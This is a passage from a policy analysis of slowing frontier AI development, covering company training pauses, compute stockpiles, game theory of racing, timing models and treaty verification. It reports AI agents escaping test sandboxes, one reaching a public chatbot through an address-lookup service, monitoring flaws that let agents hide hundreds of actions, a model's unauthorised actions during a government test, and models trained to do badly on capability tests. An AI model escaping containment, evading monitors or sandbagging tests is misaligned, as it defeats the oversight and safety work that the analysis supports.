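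Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models show such behaviour, and he believes another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

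His argument works well for alignment research but less well for the other defences. Legislators could have started work in 2023 without a dangerous model to study, and three more years would have helped a lot with laws with a large c. But people may tolerate only a limited amount of delay. If so, there is a case for saving most of it until researchers have models that show the dangerous behaviour.

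### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which gives at least a little evidence about what developers do with extra time. In July, thousands of its AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20.

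OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. Meanwhile, engineers separated the test environments more thoroughly from the internet and from each other. They also extended automatic monitoring to all training and testing in which the more capable models used tools. This monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Smaller experiments and product work continued. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development because of safety concerns.

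On September 20, about a month after OpenAI announced these improvements, another agent escaped. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a service that looks up internet addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This time OpenAI stopped running its most capable models. It said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

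The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The exercise also uncovered the Brotli flaw. Training resumed on October 1.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, less than two weeks after OpenAI resumed, according to FutureSearch (2026). That release must have been in preparation for months, so it is weak evidence of whether Google would respond to a longer pause. President Trump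 rejected a general slowdown, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon, 2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it has a strong reason to, even when it has close rivals. They were also very short. If capability doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves a model about 8% less capable than it would otherwise have been, and an 11-day stop about 6%. OpenAI complained of great cost and delays, but neither pause could have made it lose a large lead.

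The first pause was not enough to prevent another escape. Most of the work in both pauses went into containing and monitoring the models, although OpenAI also extended the training that discourages cheating and deception. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, reported several flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

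Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. A pause with a fixed end date may end before such controls are in place. OpenAI's test for ending its second pause was better because it depended on results, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had passed. The company says it expects to "hit pause" again.

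### Stockpiled computing power

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would delay progress, which would then come all at once when the pause ended. If developers stopped training for two years but kept buying chips, they could restart with far more computing power than before. Wiblin says the world's available computing power for AI triples every year, so after two years there would be nine times as much.

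Training methods improve as well. For simplicity, we assume that they also make computing power three times as effective each year. Without a slowdown, effective computing power then grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. The table shows what several kinds of slowdown would change.

| What happens for two years | Effective computing power at the end | Sudden jump at the end | Lasting delay |
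|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 81 times | None | None |
| Training stops, but chips and methods keep advancing | 81 times | 81-fold | None |
| Training and work on methods stop, but chips keep accumulating | 9 times | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Training, methods and chips all stop | No change | None | 2 years |
| Training continues, but chips and methods advance at half speed | 9 times | None | 1 year |

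Pausing only training has the worst result in this example. Lawmakers and diplomats would still get two extra years, but alignment researchers would see no intermediate models and would then face an 81-fold jump. Slowing to half speed would delay AI as long as a two-year stop in both training and methods, without the jump, and would give researchers a steady supply of new models to study.

The real jump would probably be smaller. Training a large model takes months, chips would be busy serving customers, and investors might buy fewer chips if no new models were coming. But the stockpile would keep much of its value. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, and that companies still use many chips six to eight years after they were made.

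A rule could also prevent the jump by limiting each new model to at most three times the effective computing power of the one before. Developers would then need four generations of models to use up an 81-fold stockpile, and could test each generation before starting the next. So the objection is strong against a pause that limits only training and then ends abruptly, but it does not apply to a slowdown that also covers chips and methods.

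### Careful developers falling behind

A pause may let a careless developer overtake a careful one. According to Axios, American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down.

The danger of pausing depends on how much more careful the developer is than its rivals and how close behind they are. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of being first to build very powerful AI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is. A careless rival would be first the other 20% of the time, with a 40% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%, or 24%. Now suppose a pause lets the careful developer halve its own risk to 10%. The pause lowers the total risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below about 47%, at which point the total would be 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 40%, or about 24% again.

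A developer with a clear lead can therefore stop for some time without losing it, but one with rivals a few weeks behind usually can't unless they stop too. In Gan's model of the race, rivals respond by slowing down partway, which would help. The pauses of 2026 don't test that prediction, because Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with and may have stopped only for that reason.

### Models of the best time to launch

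A delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, to which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a lot of weight in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and most illnesses.

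In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years. If it fails, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately gives them a longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success meant 60 years of life instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

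Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before a successful launch and m₁ the chance after it. If the risk of catastrophe at launch, P, shrinks at a constant rate λ, the expected number of years of life for a launch at time t is

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P) ÷ m₁

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect after it if they survive that long. Setting the derivative to zero shows that they should wait until the risk has fallen to

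P* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ)

and should launch at once if it is already lower. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the best delays are:

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

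Bostrom finds that the best delay to superintelligence is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, though most of these delays are under ten years. If research makes little progress, waiting achieves almost nothing while people continue to die. If it progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now.

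The best delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left would prefer to wait only about four months, compared with nine years for the average person. A leader near the end of life might therefore have a personal reason to hurry. If ordinary medicine doubled average remaining life to 80 years, the best delay for the average person would rise to about 15 years.

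Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out people not yet born. That is a very large omission for a question about extinction, and he acknowledges it, leaving the effect on future generations for later work. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked why the interests of existing people should be so central. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers the paper an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

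Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) comes closer to the question of humanity's survival. By waiting, humanity reduces the risk from AI but remains exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war. If those threats have a yearly chance h of causing extinction and end with a successful launch, the chance of survival is highest when the AI risk has fallen to

P* = h ÷ (h + λ)

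If h is 0.1% and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until the risk is below 1%. Starting from 50%, this takes about 38 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's version. If h is 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises to 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be worth taking, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept a much higher risk.

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how long humanity should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the simplest version, people should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk. If growth is 10%, the risk is 1%, and a year of life is currently worth six years of consumption, they should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten.

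How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. If doubling their consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of one), they should run it for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster (a coefficient of two), they should stop after 4.5 years, with a risk of about 4%. Bostrom notes that Jones finds a much higher total risk acceptable if AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

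Economic growth could also reduce existential risk. As Bostrom summarises it, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth would shorten this dangerous period. But his argument depends on protection catching up as people get richer. If capability grows faster than defences can, the extra wealth may come too late to pay for them.

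For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the pause, researchers could do safety work on the actual system. This plan only works if developers can keep the finished system contained. The escapes at OpenAI cast doubt on that, because those agents did harm before the company had released them.

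### When delay lowers the total risk

Delay lowers the total risk only if it makes each step in capability safer. Suppose AI capability must double six more times before defences are permanently good enough. At four months per doubling this takes two years, and at eight months it takes four. Suppose also that each doubling carries a 4% risk of catastrophe at the faster speed, and that other threats, including AI models already public, add 1% a year until defences reach that point.

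| | Risk per doubling | Time taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4% | 2 years | 23.3% |
| Slow, with good use of the time | 2% | 4 years | 14.9% |
| Slow, with no use of the time | 4% | 4 years | 24.8% |

If nobody uses the extra time, the slowdown postpones the danger from new models and adds two years of exposure to other threats. Total risk stays the same if the risk per doubling falls to about 3.7%. So a small reduction per doubling is enough, provided that the yearly risk from other threats is low. If those threats added 5% a year, the risk per doubling would have to fall to about 2.3%.

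A slowdown is most likely to pass this test for loss of control, if alignment researchers can study a steady series of models and developers act on what they find. It is also promising for laws and treaties that take years to prepare. It will probably only postpone the danger if chips and methods accumulate during a temporary ban, if careless developers use the time to catch up, or if alignment is so hard that a few more years of research make no difference. A slowdown in training doesn't protect against attackers who already have capable enough models, and it helps them by giving them longer to plan, unless defenders use the time to fix the flaws those models can exploit.

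## Agreements between companies and between states

A slowdown protects people best when all the leading developers take part, but each developer may gain by continuing while the others hold back. In September 2026 the leaders of four large AI companies said publicly that they wanted development to slow down. By December they still had no agreement to limit its pace.

### Why rivals who want to slow down keep racing

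Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome, first for A and then for B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both developers would rather slow and get 3 each than race and get 1 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

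The dilemma depends on racing alone being worth 4. A developer that thinks its own hurried AI might cause a disaster may value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down if its rival did, but would still race if its rival raced. This game, known as a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, both slowing down or both racing, and which one happens depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability r, slowing is worth 3r to A and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so A should slow down if r is at least one half.

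Trust gets harder with more rivals. Suppose one racing rival is enough to spoil the result, and each rival is 90% likely to hold back. A can then be 53% confident that six rivals will all hold back, but only 48% confident that seven will, at which point it should race.

Reassuring AI companies that their rivals will slow down may be enough to make them slow down too if they are in a stag hunt, but it achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that is certain of this has even more to gain by racing. Outsiders can't easily tell which game the companies are playing, because executives in either one have reason to say that everyone should slow down.

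### What makes restraint stable

A penalty for cheating can make restraint stable in the prisoner's dilemma. If the other party detects cheating with probability p and the penalty lowers the cheater's payoff by F, racing against a slow rival has an expected payoff of 4 − pF. Restraint is stable when this is no more than 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, so pF must be at least 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the parties would detect at least half of all cheating, and a penalty of 10 is enough if they would detect at least a tenth. Verification, which is how the parties check on each other, raises p, so smaller penalties are enough.

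Renewed racing can also serve as the penalty for cheating. Suppose A promises to slow down only while B does, and has probability p of noticing in time that B has started racing. B's expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, and B should keep the agreement if p is at least one third. Noticing in time is the difficult part, because if A discovers the cheating a year later, it may be too far behind to respond.

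Developers can also sign more safely if an agreement takes effect only once both have joined, because neither can end up slowing down alone. But a single holdout can then keep the agreement from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them still have not.

Side payments help when one party values restraint much more than the other. If A values a joint slowdown at 6 and B values it at 3, A can pay B 1.5 for complying. Each then has 4.5, more than the 4 it would get by cheating. Between states, the payment could be computer chips or access to advanced AI services. Payments help less between equals, because each would have to pay the other the same amount.

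### The appeals of July and September 2026

The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described the same problem. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to create "the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge raises r in a stag hunt. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

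On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were the recent acceleration of AI research and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had persuaded him that more capable agents with similar goals could do catastrophic damage. He did not want training to stop. His plan had three parts:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team lasting access like that of its own employees, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
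- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This is a sensible place to start, because evaluators make broken promises easier to detect, and a company loses little by admitting them even if no other company does.

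His rivals responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier industry appeals, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Nobody had yet defined "slow", so agreeing did not commit the companies to any specific action.

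Altman's one concrete promise was that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, used a similar point against the companies. Late the same night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, he would regard the appeal as a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks was right that companies can slow down alone, but in the table a developer that does so while its rival races gets 0, so a refusal to go first is poor evidence of bad faith. His challenge is stronger if the game is a stag hunt, because a company that truly wants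 to slow down can then build trust with small, visible steps that it can take alone at little risk.

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China, which Trump thinks the United States will win with as little regulation as possible.

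His refusal meant that the most important missing party, the American government, would stay out. Only a government could bind companies that had not volunteered, and only the American government could negotiate with China on their behalf. Amodei had acknowledged that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. With a six-month lead, they could delay by six months in total, after which they would need an agreement with China or have to speed up again.

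### The antitrust dispute

American competition law makes even a voluntary agreement risky. Rivals who agree to hold back their products usually break the law, even if their motives are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If the expected damages exceeded 2 on the table's scale, a joint slowdown would leave each company worse off than the race.

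Amodei therefore asked for an exemption. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But after the September appeals, several powerful officials publicly opposed the idea.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones work together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reposts Politico's account of a Senate hearing that day, at which Josh Hawley said "absolutely not" and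 accused the companies of wanting to collude. Ted Cruz said that executives who thought they were about to destroy the world should stop. A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Hawley objected to companies setting the limits among themselves, not to regulating AI. That same day, he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

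Soon afterwards, subscribers to AI services sued. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes their claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, harming paying customers. The companies had announced no joint limit, so the plaintiffs relied on public statements by company leaders. Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even conversations about the pace of development.

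The suspicion of collusion has some basis, because training a new model is expensive and companies that all agreed to train less while charging the same prices would probably make more money. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but also suggests how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

But whether a limit protects the incumbents depends on what it restricts. A cap on how fast the most capable models improve slows the leaders and lets smaller rivals catch up, while requiring expensive audits and licences for every developer would increase the leaders' advantage. A limit set by law would also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies are allowed to lobby together for a rule that binds them all.

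Companies have options short of an antitrust exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on safety talks between companies. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already review a plan in advance and say that it does not intend to challenge it. Such a review would help companies share test results or warn each other of incidents, but it would not stop customers from suing, and regulators might be less willing to approve a joint limit on progress.

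### What had changed by December

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

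The accord created no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The outside auditors could make broken promises easier to detect. But the accord did not limit the speed of development, so a company could comply fully and still develop AI as fast as before.

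In November, Amodei (2026) responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit so that AI could not fully take over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development as a whole. Amodei still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following the principles voluntarily.

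| Proposal | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had promised to |
| Common safety standards | Six companies had agreed to meet regularly and write them |
| Antitrust exemption | Not granted |
| Joint limit on the pace of development | None, either voluntary or in law |
| Coordination with China | A hotline for reporting AI incidents, but no limits on development |

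Progress was therefore greatest on measures that make violations of a limit easier to detect, although no limit existed yet. This order makes some sense, since companies would be unwise to accept a limit that nobody could check.

A speed limit would also have to specify what it measures. Legislators could cap the growth in computing power from one model to the next, but developers would still gain from better methods. Legislators could instead cap scores on capability tests, but companies could train models to do badly on them. A cap on how much research AI systems do without human approval would most directly target the danger that worries Amodei. Somebody would have to watch the work inside each laboratory, which evaluators with employee-like access could do.

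### How states could check on each other

No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so each state must be able to detect violations by the others. Advanced AI is easier to monitor than most software because it needs large numbers of specialised chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to registered data centres. Chinese chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

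Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect the construction, the power lines and the waste heat, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

To check that, inspectors need evidence from the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. They would need only a modest sample. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a random check of n chips would find at least one of them with probability

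1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were involved, a check of 300 would find at least one 95% of the time, whether the site had ten thousand chips or a million. This calculation does not cover chips the inspectors don't know about.

For those, states would depend more on people coming forward. If 300 engineers worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, the same formula would give a 95% chance that somebody did. But a government that frightens one engineer into silence probably frightens all of them, so the real chance is lower. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. It ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and kept most of it hidden until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

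*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer missed half of all violations and the failures were independent, all six together would miss fewer than 2%, while the three human layers alone would miss 12.5%.

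Satellite images, chip registers and the human layers are closest to ready because states have used similar methods for nuclear and chemical weapons. Baker and colleagues found that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technical devices. A device must resist tampering by a government that physically holds it, and must not leak the owner's secrets to the inspectors. *Pacing the Frontier*, many of whose signatories run frontier research, still said in July 2026 that the necessary tools did not exist.

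How much equipment for detecting violations must be ready at the start depends on the agreement. States can begin with declarations, visits and a limit loose enough that only a very large violation would matter, then tighten the limit as the equipment improves.

### The main treaty proposals

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest, as ABC News summarises them, would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

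The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a much stricter agreement. In November 2025 its researchers published the full text of an example treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely.

| Agreement | What it would restrict | What the parties would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses | Helping to make biological weapons, and similar acts | Safeguards on public models |
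| Tests before release | Release of models that fail shared tests | Test results, and whether the released model is the tested one |
| Speed limit | The rate at which AI improves its successors | Research inside laboratories, including on unreleased models |
| Halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Nearly all advanced chips, and the work of many researchers |

The institute's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the ban's threshold. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be moved to monitored sites. The draft can exempt smaller clusters because 16 H100s, running at a typical 40% of their top speed, perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per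 second and would need about five years to reach the banned level.

Better training methods would weaken any such threshold. If they made computing power three times as effective each year, then after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ now, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with a small number of chips may be able to develop a useful idea.

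The institute's researchers acknowledged that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and ending the American lead, and that it would cost investors money and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also thought it would create some opportunities for authoritarian control, though fewer than the present course. They judged the treaty technically sufficient if states adopted it at the time, but conceded that the political will to do so did not exist.

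The institute and Amodei disagree mainly about whether developers can learn to make AI safe while they continue to build it. If they can, a speed limit gives them useful time and is politically easier than a halt. If nobody can control superintelligence with foreseeable methods, a speed limit only postpones the disaster, and a halt is justified despite its much greater drawbacks.

### Chinese positions

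Chinese officials have endorsed the goal of keeping AI under human control. The foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 included this goal, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

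The Chinese government objects strongly to attempts to hold China back. The 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the accompanying action plan emphasised wider access to AI alongside safety. None of these documents proposes a limit on how fast AI advances.

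This clearly conflicts with Amodei's plan, which combines talks with continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If the United States offers a speed limit while withholding chips, the Chinese government may see the offer as a way to preserve the American lead.

The United States might let China buy more chips for monitored data centres in return for inspections and a shared limit. Inspectors would then also know where more of China's chips were. China would keep the chips if the agreement later collapsed. Delivering them in smaller batches over several years, with each batch conditional on compliance, would reduce that risk.

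The incident hotline, which the White House announced during a state visit in September 2026, avoids this dispute because it gives neither side an advantage. If an escaped AI agent were attacking foreign computers, a warning sent over the hotline could stop a government from mistaking the attack for an act of war.

### Evasion, enforcement and delay

The smuggling of American chips shows that verification is still far from adequate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between ten thousand and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Running together, 140,000 chips as powerful as H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours. The parties would therefore have to find most of the chips already sold, as well as register new ones.

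Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because China has not agreed to them and has no reason to help. Under a treaty that its government wanted to keep, Chinese police would look for hidden chips too. An agreement can also work despite some evasion, provided that the parties discover any large project before it produces a decisive advantage.

Enforcement could start a war. The institute's draft treaty would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment of a state that was building superintelligence, so a mistaken accusation would be very dangerous. If a serious violation occurred in 5% of years, and monitors caught 90% of violations but also raised a false alarm in 5% of the years without one, slightly more than half of their alarms would be false. States would need several steps between an alarm and an attack, such as a demand for access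 within days, a halt in chip deliveries, and a temporary, monitored shutdown of the suspected site.

War is also possible without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI even without a treaty. If an agreement cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 4%, it would lower the total risk as long as enforcement raised the chance of war by less than about 6 percentage points. The chance of war could even fall if the agreement reduced the fear that leads to preventive attacks.

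Negotiations may take too long. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments had agreed at the United Nations in Geneva to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in that time.

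But the Geneva talks include many countries and work by consensus, so one reluctant government can delay everyone. An agreement on frontier AI could begin with the two states whose companies lead the field. In 1963, after years of deadlock over inspections, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to verify. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three governments the year before, and AI negotiators may also have to wait for a frightening event. Preparing draft agreements and inspection equipment in advance would let them act before the fear faded.

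### Which routes an agreement would lower

A working speed limit or halt on AI development would reduce the risk of loss of control most. A limit that bound only American companies would achieve part of this reduction until their lead ran out. An agreement between states would probably also reduce the chance of war if both sides trusted the inspections, since neither would have to guess how close the other was to a decisive advantage. If one side suspected the other of breaking the agreement, war could become more likely than with no agreement.

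How much an agreement would reduce misuse depends largely on its terms. Shared tests before release would keep some dangerous capabilities away from the public, and the narrow ban on weapons uses would give governments a common reason to enforce safeguards. However, terrorists would not sign, and they could keep using any models they had already downloaded.

An agreement might do little to prevent a seizure of power, or might even make one easier. Inspectors could reveal a secret military project, but a government that registers every large cluster of chips also learns how to deny those chips to its opponents. An agreement would hardly affect the gradual loss of human influence, because none of the four kinds restricts how employers and ministries use the models they already have.

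## The competence of companies and governments

A slowdown or an agreement works only if someone can carry it out. Inspectors must be able to recognise a forbidden training run, and a company that promises to stop its agents must be able to stop all of them. Institutional competence is the ability of a company or government to notice a problem, judge it correctly and act in time, and Soares thought humanity had very little of it.

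### Five steps at which institutions fail

The table divides competence into five steps and gives an example of how failure at each step could allow loss of control or misuse.

| Step | Loss of control | Misuse for mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff do not see that a model behaves differently outside its tests | A company does not realise that ten harmless-looking accounts belong to one group |
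| Judge | Managers treat a sign of deception as an ordinary bug | The company and the police each hold half the evidence, and neither thinks it serious |
| Decide | Only the chief executive can stop the training run, and a launch is due | Agencies argue about which of them is responsible |
| Carry out | Engineers cannot find and shut down every copy of the model | Police cannot trace the group, or a DNA supplier ignores their warning |
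| Correct | Engineers close the gap one agent used and leave similar gaps open | The company bans the accounts, and the group moves to another company's model |

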